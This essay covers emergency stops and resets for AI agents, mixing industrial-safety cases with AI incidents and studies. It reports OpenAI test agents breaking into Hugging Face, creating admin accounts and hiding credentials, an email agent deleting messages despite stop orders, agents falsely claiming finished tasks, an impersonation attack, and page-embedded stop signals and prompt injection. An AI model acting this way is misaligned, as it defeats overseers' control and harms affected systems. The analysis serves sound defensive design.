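In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had to stop the agents, and for a week neither knew that the other was involved. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure and stopped it there.

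The intrusion lasted about four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not name its source. During the investigation, the company asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported. The company then turned to GLM, an open model.

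OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the disclosure. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face.

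OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, seven days after their last recorded action at Hugging Face and four days after the public disclosure. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

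Hugging Face could protect itself without this information because it controlled its own end of the network. Its cut did not reach OpenAI's models or the programs running them. OpenAI was still running evaluations of the same type when its alert came, six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI then had to cut the agents off at several layers. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff terminated six Pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which the models had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using as a message board. Perez notes that this channel between agents is another place to intervene, missing from the list of six sites. The same day, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and at first denied outgoing network access to all work in that research environment.

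By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked away the models' weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Confirming that a stop is complete requires a full list of what was running, and OpenAI's list had been missing that version for six days.

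## Who can trigger the stop, and when they do

Even a stop that reaches every part of an agent does nothing until somebody notices the danger and triggers it. OpenAI didn't halt its agents when Hugging Face shut them out, because OpenAI's staff didn't yet know the agents were theirs.

### Many people may stop a machine, few may reset it

Anyone near a machine may press its emergency stop, including a visitor who doesn't know how the machine works, because a needless stop wastes a few minutes of production, but someone could lose a hand if nobody stops the machine when it's necessary. Far fewer people may reset it, because resetting too soon puts people in danger, while waiting too long wastes production.

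Letting anyone press the button assumes that people nearby can see the hazard and reach the button, and that stopping by mistake does little harm. Limiting who can reset it assumes that those few people can come quickly and judge whether the danger is over.

Where a mistaken stop is dangerous, regulators also limit who can trigger one. Perez describes a California rule for oil refineries, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Under the rule, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

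Stopping the refund agent by mistake does little harm, so the shop doesn't need a rule like California's. But few people there can see the hazard. The supervisor who has the button sees at most one refund at a time, while the bookkeeper may be the first to see that the day's refunds have tripled. The shop should therefore give the trigger to everyone on its staff who might notice something wrong, not only to the people who run the agent.

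The shop shouldn't give the trigger to the whole public, because some people would misuse it. Greater Anglia, a British train company, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, according to Perez. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways tolerate this and fine the culprits, but a person has to be on the train to set off its alarm. A script running anywhere in the world could press a stop button on a public web page, and press it again after every reset. If each member of staff has a login, the shop can also record who pressed the button and ask them what they saw.

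### Two accidents on one escalator

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Cambridge Day reported that more than a dozen riders passed him during the next 20 minutes. According to Perez, two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody called for help for about 20 minutes. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did at 5:21. By then the man's clothes had tightened around his neck, and he died ten days later.

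The button was within reach, anyone was allowed to press it, and stopping the escalator would have caused almost no disruption. The hazard may have been less obvious at the time than in hindsight, because a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn can look drunk or asleep. But the two riders who pulled at him saw that he needed help, and either didn't think of the button or didn't want to use it. A camera recorded everything, yet staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him, as Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reported. Similarly, an agent's logs won't help anyone stop it in time unless someone reads them while it is running.

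The transit authority, the MBTA, then began making announcements about the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she injured her hand. This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH (2026), and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

The announcements may have helped, but two accidents can't establish that. The July rider was just ahead of the woman when she fell, whereas most of the February riders came upon a man already lying down.

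Washington's transit authority kept quiet about the emergency stop buttons on its escalators for fear of pranksters, Perez writes, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Even professionals hesitate. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. A shop that wants its staff to press the button should have them practise when nothing is wrong.

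### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

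In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off that acted inside the system in real time. In the rest, a company withdrew its own product, or a government agency, court or platform intervened.

The 80% doesn't mean that people ignored a stop button in four cases out of five. In 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible in principle but the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. In the other 340, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it, as on the escalator. Combining Perez's figures gives a breakdown by how independently the system acted:

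| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 (22%) | 538 (61%) |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 (49%) | 59 (28%) |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 (39%) | 35 (29%) |

People stopped agentic systems more often than other kinds. Still, in 47 of the 82 cases where nobody stopped an agentic system, somebody could have. Perez found that the system resisted in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one of them, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

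These figures are a rough guide to agents like the shop's, because Perez's agentic group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and an "available" stop can be either a switch or a legal power. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been available, so the last two columns of the table are the least certain. Their answers were also less consistent on how autonomous a system was. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed in advance, then rechecked 24 mostly harder cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

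The database also leaves out most successes, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. And the rules don't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. The 80% therefore describes reported failures, not AI systems in general.

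### Telling an agent to stop by phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, immediately noticed an AI agent misbehaving but had no working trigger within reach to stop it. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on a Mac mini, to an email inbox and told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop, without effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported, and had to run to the computer to end the program.

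According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to ask first during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Accounts of the damage differ. That entry describes the agent as having "attempted" to delete emails, while according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds. All of these accounts are based on Yue's own.

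The messages from the phone only added text to the model's input, and the model could continue its task despite them. They were requests, so they failed the first requirement for a stop, which is to work without the agent's cooperation. Ending the program on the Mac mini met that requirement, but only someone at the computer could do it.

A phone can still work as a proper trigger. The harness could watch incoming messages for one fixed command and halt the agent before the model reads anything. For the refund agent, a button on the supervisor's phone could write "stopped" to the record that the gateway checks. A trigger that works only while the agent is idle isn't much use, so the shop would need to test this one while the agent is in the middle of a task.

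### How a slow reset discourages people from pressing

A latching stop makes a false alarm more expensive, because the agent stays down until somebody resets it. Suppose *p* is the chance that the agent is doing real harm, *H* is the harm that a stop would avert, and *C* is the cost of a false stop. Pressing the button averts *pH* on average and wastes *(1 − p)C*. It pays when the first is larger than the second, which works out as:

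*p > C / (H + C)*

The formula counts downtime as a loss only when the alarm is false, on the assumption that a real fault would put the agent out of service anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop would avert $50,000 of harm and each hour of downtime costs $2,000. The longer the reset takes, the surer someone has to be before pressing the stop is worthwhile.

| Time until the reset | Cost of a false stop | Pressing pays if the chance of real harm is above |
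|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $200 | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | $2,000 | 4% |
| 24 hours | $48,000 | 49% |
| Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | $128,000 | 72% |

If a reset takes six minutes, a vague suspicion is reason enough to press the stop. If the only person with the key has gone home for the weekend, a sensible employee would look for more evidence first, while the agent keeps running.

This undermines the rule in ISO 13850 that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing. A designer can't meet that rule just by telling staff to press without thinking, because they will know what happened to the last person who shut the agent down for a day. False stops must actually cause little loss. In this example, keeping the threshold under 5% means being able to complete a reset within about an hour and twenty minutes whenever the agent is running. The shop could keep more than one key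 holder on call, or run the agent only while a key holder is available.

A stop can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. An employee who waits another hour for more evidence may become surer that something is wrong, but the stop may then prevent less harm.

### When people are too slow

Software can do most of its damage before anyone understands the problem. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and the old code there sent large numbers of unintended orders. If the loss built up evenly, at roughly $10 million a minute, a stop after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

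Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the system while it was running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse.

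An automatic trigger can work without a diagnosis of the problem. In a chemical plant, sensors start a shutdown when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit. The refund agent could have a limit of 30 refunds an hour. It was paying about 100 an hour, so the limit would have halted it after about 18 minutes and prevented about 170 of the 200 refunds. But the same limit would also halt the agent the day after a kettle recall, when 100 refunds an hour might be correct.

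More elaborate monitors look for a pattern across many steps. Perez cites one that flagged 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because nearly all of an agent's runs are harmless. Suppose one of the refund agent's runs in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of bad runs but also flags 1% of good ones. In a typical week of about 1,000 runs, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms and at most one real one, so about 9% of its alarms would be real.

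By the table's thresholds, a 9% chance justifies a stop that takes six minutes to reset, but not one that takes a day. Whether a monitor is worth its cost therefore depends on how long the reset takes.

False alarms also lead people to disregard real ones. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure in the equipment. Perez recounts that the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar condensation problem, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

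The monitor could pause the agent and call a supervisor, which would allow a fast response without a day's downtime for every false alarm. During the pause, the gateway would refuse new requests. The supervisor could lift the pause within minutes or press the emergency stop, which only the key holder can reset. If nobody answers the call, the pause should continue.

### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

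The person nearest to the harm may have no connection with the agent. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and doesn't know how the system works. A red button on the oven would solve this by cutting the heat, whoever was controlling the oven. Websites have no such button for visiting agents, although a site's owner can refuse a connection if they recognise the visitor as harmful.

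Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a website's owner could halt somebody else's agent using only text on a page. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or scanning a shop's website for weaknesses. The second page each agent visited contained a stop signal. The researchers counted how many agents halted as soon as they encountered it, excluding those that had already refused the task. They also gave agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same signals.

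| Signal on the page | Harmful agents that halted at once (average) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by automated trials on several models | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised on one other model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Halting rates differed widely between models. The best combination, a Grok-4.3 agent that could also see images of the page, halted 98% of the time. Across all the signals, agents built on GPT-5.2 halted 46% of the time and agents built on Gemma4 only 9%. The signals were much less effective when an agent's instructions told it in advance to ignore them, and the most effective text then halted about 16% of agents. Anyone who sends out an agent to do harm can add such an instruction, so the method is least dependable against the people it is meant to stop.

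The second column of results shows an equally serious problem. The two signals that halted the most agents also ruined most of the harmless work, so a shop that put either one on every page would block its customers' shopping assistants along with the intruders. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where harm is concentrated, such as payment and account pages.

A real website would probably stop a smaller share of agents than the test did. The test ensured that every agent received the signal, but on a real site some agents would never open the page or would read it in a form that left the signal out. The researchers ran each combination once and used only GPT-5.2 for the harmless tasks. They measured whether agents halted, not whether any harm followed.

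Like Yue's messages from the phone, a signal of this kind works only if the model follows it. It also doesn't latch, because the website's owner has no control over the agent's next run, which may start normally. If text on a page can halt an agent, a stranger can also halt a useful one by planting a false stop request in the data it reads.

Outsiders are better placed to stop an agent when they control something it needs, as Hugging Face did with its own network. For the refund agent, the payment company is the best-placed outsider, and it may notice an unusual run of refunds before the shop does. It could hold the refunds without waiting for the shop, provided the two have agreed beforehand when it may do so and whom it should call.

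## Who can reset the stop, and what serves as the key

Whoever can reset a stop decides how long it lasts. For machines, ISO 13850 requires a person to reset the emergency stop deliberately, but in the 2015 edition ISO advises that buttons needing a key for release "should be avoided". This design borrows its key from panic alarms.

A key left in an emergency stop button can injure the hand of the next person who strikes the button, according to the switch maker IDEC. The standard doesn't ban key-reset buttons, but a manufacturer that uses one must describe the correct use of the key in the machine's instructions and warn people to insert it only to release the button.

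The objection doesn't apply directly to agents, because a password can't injure anyone's hand, but it shows the problem with putting the trigger and the reset in the same place. If the shop put both controls on one web page behind the key holder's login, the bookkeeper couldn't stop the refund agent.

### Personal padlocks and separate reset buttons

When several people are working inside a machine, one of them could reset the stop without knowing where the others are. Keys in buttons helped prevent this. IDEC points out that the standards don't require protection against unintended resets, and it suggests padlocks, which fit on buttons it sells. After someone presses the stop, each worker fastens a personal padlock to it and keeps the key, so nobody can release the button until the last padlock comes off. The padlocks don't obstruct the trigger, because workers attach them only after it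 is pressed, but they don't turn the button into a lockout device.

For lockout, OSHA (2021) requires each worker to fit a personal lock. An enquirer described three workers replacing a pump under their supervisor's lock. The supervisor logged the three workers in writing and made sure they were all clear before removing the lock. OSHA answered that this did not comply. A worker's own lock stays in place even if the supervisor makes a mistake, such as misreading the log.

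The equivalent for an agent is a set of personal holds:

*may reset = everyone who placed a hold has removed it*

Suppose the supervisor believes that deleting the bad note about kettles has fixed the refund agent, but the bookkeeper is still finding wrong payments. The bookkeeper's hold keeps the agent stopped. But one person who goes on holiday can also keep the agent stopped for a fortnight, so the shop needs an agreed way to remove an absent person's hold.

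ISO 13849-1 sets conditions for a manual reset after a safeguard, such as a gate, has stopped a machine. The reset requires a deliberate action on a separate, manually operated device. It takes effect only if all the safety functions are working and, like the reset of an emergency stop, it can't itself start the machine. The device sits outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, one solution is to require the person to go in and press a button, then press a second button outside within a limited time.

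A supervisor can't see into an agent from a desk, so the pair of buttons is the better pattern to copy. The first button could be on the page that lists the queued refunds, and the second could accept the key only within ten minutes of the first being pressed. This wouldn't guarantee a careful inspection, but nobody could reset the stop without opening the list.

### What a physical key provides

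A key switch on a wall, away from the stop button, avoids the injury and still has four useful properties. Few keys exist, somebody has to bring one to the switch, the company can record who has each one, and the machine can't use the key, which is true of a saw without any special design.

Digital credentials have these properties to very different degrees:

| What serves as the key | Scarce | Needs a person present | Holder known | Out of the agent's reach |
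|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical key in a wall switch | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps a record | Yes |
| Password | No, anyone who learns it has a copy | No | Only if nobody shares it | Only if the agent can't read or guess it |
| Stored token | No | No | It identifies an account, not a person | No, because programs are its usual users |
| One-time code on a phone | Mostly | Usually, to type it in | Yes, if the phone is personal | Only if the agent can't read the phone's messages |
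| Hardware key that needs a touch | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one person keeps it | Yes, but software may disguise what the touch approves |
| Two people, each with a hardware key | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes, unless the agent misleads both |

Passwords do badly on every count. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online logins, don't classify passwords as replay-resistant, because the same password works every time. A program that records the password once could reset the stop months later. Stored tokens are worse. The harness already uses one to issue refunds with nobody present, whereas a reset should require someone to be there.

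A one-time code stops working after its first use, so a copy of a used code is useless. But NIST forbids sending such codes by email, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox. Email is also risky if one of the shop's agents answers customers' messages, because that agent might find the code in the inbox. People type in codes from a phone by hand, so a fake page can collect a code and pass it on to the real page.

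A hardware key is a small device that creates a cryptographic key and never releases it, so software on the computer can't copy the key. Some login systems instead copy keys between a person's devices for convenience. To use a hardware key, the computer sends the device a random challenge, and the device signs it. AI models' hacking ability has also made keys held only in software less secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

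The touch matters as much as the hardware, because a program can use a device that signs without one whenever someone leaves it plugged in. The touch shows what NIST calls "authentication intent", which is meant to make it harder for malware to use the key without its owner's knowledge. A face scan doesn't always show intent, because a phone's camera may capture its owner's face while they are doing something else.

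A touch proves that somebody touched the device, but not that they meant to approve a reset. If an agent controls the supervisor's laptop, it could show an ordinary login request on the screen while sending the device a reset to sign. The shop should therefore keep one computer only for resets and make sure no agent can use it.

Requiring two people protects against a stolen key and against one person's bad judgment, but it can slow the reset, and a slow reset makes staff reluctant to press the stop. Suppose each key holder can respond within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single key holder is then available in 90% of cases, and two named people are both available in 81%. If the shop has three key holders and accepts any two, the figure rises to:

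*0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.97*

So a shop that wants two approvals should appoint at least three people.

### Agents that can issue their own key

A supervisor's hardware key gives little protection if the agent can register another one. An agent with administrator rights may be able to change another user's password, enrol a new device or give its own account permission to reset the stop.

An AI agent could undermine a key-only reset without trying to escape. Suppose a shop has stopped its refund agent, and a second agent helps staff who have lost access to their accounts. Someone reports that the refund agent's reset key is missing, and the helpdesk agent issues a replacement, as it does for every other lost credential.

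Real agents have had rights this broad. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents with email accounts, memory and chat channels misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's emails. They could run any command on their own virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit the files that held their instructions. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach all files, credentials and services, which would include any reset password the owner had saved there. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident went further and created the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI later removed.

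The process for issuing keys needs as much protection as the keys themselves. NIST requires strong authentication before anyone adds a new login method to an account, and it requires that the account's owner be notified through a separate channel. The shop could similarly require an existing reset key before anyone adds another, so that general administrator rights aren't enough. NIST also encourages people to have at least two means of logging in, in case they lose one, so the shop could keep a spare hardware key in its safe.

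The agent's own credentials should also be invalidated after a stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual kill switch, recommends revoking the agent's authority in a way that invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Revocation doesn't require the agent's cooperation. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments called sandboxes, issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones, so any copies the agent hid no longer work.

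But new credentials also restore the agent's access. If a sandbox restarts after a crash and automatically receives new credentials, the restart undoes the revocation without anyone using the reset key. The program that issues credentials therefore has to check the stop record first, as the gateway does.

### The Triton attack and a key in the wrong position

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut a plant down when its ordinary controls fail to keep it safe. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the Triton malware could give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

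The controllers had a physical key switch that let engineers change a controller's program in the "program" position and blocked all changes in the "run" position. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security company Dragos, found that the switch was in the program position while the plant was operating. Tampering would have been much less likely with the switch set to run.

In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Kling of Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, called the switch position probably the most significant of the plant's mistakes. Schneider Electric had an interest in blaming its customer, but Dragos had reached a similar view of the switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial systems, describes two other weaknesses, both in the controllers' own software,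 and confirms that the malware needed the switch in the program position.

Attackers working over a network couldn't have turned the key, which is part of the appeal of physical keys, but somebody at the plant had left it turned. The plant escaped worse harm because bugs in the attackers' malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly. The plant then went into a safe state automatically, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

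ICS-CERT repeats Schneider Electric's advice never to leave the controllers in the program position and to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and secure it.

The same mistake is easy to make with a digital key. If a supervisor signed in to the reset page with a hardware key on Monday and left the page open until Friday, any program that controlled the browser could reset the stop without the key. Each touch of the key should therefore authorise only one reset of one particular stop. Any maintenance mode that bypasses the key should sound an alarm for as long as it is on.

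### An agent that obeyed a stranger

An agent that decides for itself who its owner is can mistake a stranger for the key holder. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on Discord, the chat service, to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused again.

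The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. When asked, it began preparing to shut down the system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and accepted new instructions that reassigned administrative access.

This was one demonstration in a study designed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026, and a newer model might have checked the ID in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to check the ID, and the researcher in this case persuaded the agent to rewrite its instructions.

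Ordinary software can compare the ID with a list before any message reaches the model, and the result will be the same in every channel. For an emergency stop, this check matters most at the reset, because a stranger who passes it can restart a faulty agent.

### Persuading the key holder

No lock protects against a key holder who has come to believe that the agent is safe, because that person resets the stop deliberately, with the right key and on the right computer.

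Repeated requests can sometimes wear a key holder down into approving a reset without being deceived. NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which the attacker sends so many approval requests that the person accepts one to make them stop. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts a method in which people compare two codes and tap to approve, and instead requires them to transfer the code from one device to the other. An agent's software could cause the same fatigue by accident. If a failing job sent a reset request at every retry, the key holder could receive dozens in a night. Only people should be able to request a reset, and the system should limit how often they can.

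An agent's wrong report that it has fixed a problem can do more to persuade the key holder to reset the stop than repeated requests. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, under pressure to forget a researcher, the agent Ash said that the record was gone, although the details were still in its current conversation. If the refund agent, or another agent sent to repair it, reports that it has corrected the bad note, the key holder should check that report against records that neither agent can edit.

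A second approver helps only if the two people judge separately. Suppose each would approve a dangerous restart in one case out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve it in about one case in a hundred. But if they rely on the same misleading summary, they could both approve it in almost one case in ten, and the second approval would add little except delay. To keep their judgments separate, the shop could have one of them work from the payment company's records and the other from the agent's memory.

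The key holder's incentives matter too. A manager who hears every complaint about late refunds has more incentive to believe good news about the agent than the bookkeeper, who has to account for the losses. The shop could also give the key to an outsider, much as only Cboe's trade desk can reset a clearing firm's stop.

The US government took a similar role in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block it. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

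An outsider who loses no sales while an AI system is stopped is harder to rush into resetting it, but the company waiting for the reset may not know what the outsider requires. Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance documents, and none fully specified when a stopped system may resume. A company that gives its reset key to an outsider should agree with them on the conditions for a reset before it needs one.

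### Chips that run only while someone renews their permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a built-in permission that lapses unless someone renews it, which is the reverse of a latch. Petrie's reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition. The blocks would renew their permission in four steps:

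1. The block generates a new random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser uses a private key, stored away from the chip, to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block halts its operation when nothing is left.

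An old licence can't be reused because it doesn't match the new number. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so rebooting can't end the stop. To bypass the system, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The private key is never on the chip, so a model running there can't copy it.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The larger drawback is dependence on the authoriser. A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use the key.

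A network failure could also halt legitimate work, so Petrie would let each licence last for days. This makes the stop slow, because a chip licensed for three days of full use could keep running for three days after the authoriser refuses to renew the licence. A chip that is idle half the time could run for six days, since the licence limits operations rather than hours.

Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate users. New chips take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes longer. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had proposed a quicker version in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, which existing chips might support within a year. The later paper warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip whose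 licence runs out may continue at reduced capacity, so a dangerous model would slow down but not stop.

There would be too many licence renewals for people to approve one at a time, so a program would have to sign them. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. The chips would halt if they lost contact with the authoriser, but the program would keep renewing their licences if the authoriser's staff stopped watching. To prevent that, the program could itself require a daily renewal from a person with a hardware key.

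## What has to be checked before an agent runs again

Whoever holds the reset key has to judge when it is safe to use it. On a machine, that judgment depends on a mandatory inspection before the reset. According to the clause of ISO 13850 that IDEC quotes, the purpose of the inspection is "to detect the reason for actuation". IDEC explains that a pressed button means there may have been an emergency, so somebody has to find the cause and confirm that the machine is safe.

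The latch allows time for this check. Without it, a colleague at another panel could restart the rollers before anyone had looked between them. But the latch doesn't ensure that anyone looks. A worker in a hurry can twist the button out a few seconds after someone pressed it, leaving whatever caught the first sleeve in place to catch another.

### A jammed carton and a misread note

A person who opens a stopped packaging machine may find a crushed carton between two rollers. The carton hasn't moved since the machine stopped, so its position shows what caused the fault, and removing it fixes the machine. The person can then turn the rollers by hand to check that they move freely.

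The cause of an agent's fault is harder to see. The text the model was working from may be lost when a run ends unless the harness saves it. The same input can also produce a different output the next time, because many harnesses select the model's words partly at random. Several parts can also contribute to a fault even though each looks acceptable alone. For example, the refund agent's note, "cracked kettles, accept", was a fair summary of one customer's case.

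The shop has at least five places to look:

| Possible cause | How it could lead to wrong refunds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider has switched to a new version that interprets short notes more loosely | Run the same messages through the old version |
| Instructions | They tell the agent to keep customers happy, but not when a refund is due | Add the missing rule and run the messages again |
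| Memory | The model treats the note about kettles as a general policy | Remove the note and run the messages again |
| Data the agent read | A customer's email contained a hidden instruction to refund every kettle | Search the messages that arrived before the first wrong refund |
| Tool | The order lookup reports delivered parcels as damaged | Compare its answers with the order database |

Checking the instructions means checking the text that actually reached the model. Summer Yue's email agent lost the instruction to ask first when the software shortened the conversation, which would have happened even if the file on her computer had been perfect.

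Engineers can replay an agent's incident safely, which they can't do when a machine's rollers have caught someone's hand. They can copy the agent, connect the copy to a dummy refund tool, and rerun the morning's messages as often as they like.

### Restarting the refund agent with the same memory

Suppose the supervisor stops the refund agent at eleven, finds nothing obviously broken, and resets and restarts it five minutes later. The next run uses the same model and reads the same note, so when a customer asks where a kettle is, the agent refunds £40. At the morning's rate of about 100 refunds an hour, the shop could lose up to £4,000 an hour until somebody presses the button again.

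Restarting a program fixes many ordinary faults by clearing its working memory, but that doesn't help here because the shop keeps the note in a file so that it will survive a restart.

Deleting the note would probably stop the wrong refunds that day. But the model could write a similar note after the next cracked kettle, and the fault would return. The shop also needs to ask why one note could do so much damage. The agent could in effect write its own refund policy, and nothing checked refunds against orders before the money went out. A more lasting repair would be to put the refund rules in instructions that only staff can edit, and have the gateway refuse any refund for an order with no report of damage.

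### How many clean replays are enough

Suppose engineers replay 30 customer messages that ask only where a parcel is, and change one part of the agent at a time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of the agent | Wrong refunds in 30 replays |
|---|---|
| Unchanged since eleven o'clock | 27 |
| With the previous version of the model | 26 |
| With a refund rule added to the instructions | 4 |
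| With the note removed | 0 |

These results would point to the note as the main cause. Changing the model would make little difference, and the new rule would help but would not be enough on its own.

The zero is less reassuring than it looks. If a fault affects a share *r* of messages, the chance that *n* independent replays all miss it is:

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

Thirty replays would miss a fault that affects one message in ten only about 4% of the time, so the engineers could be fairly sure they had removed any fault that common. The same 30 replays would miss a fault that affects one message in a hundred about 74% of the time, and it would take 299 replays to bring that below 5%. These figures apply only to the kinds of message the engineers thought to include.

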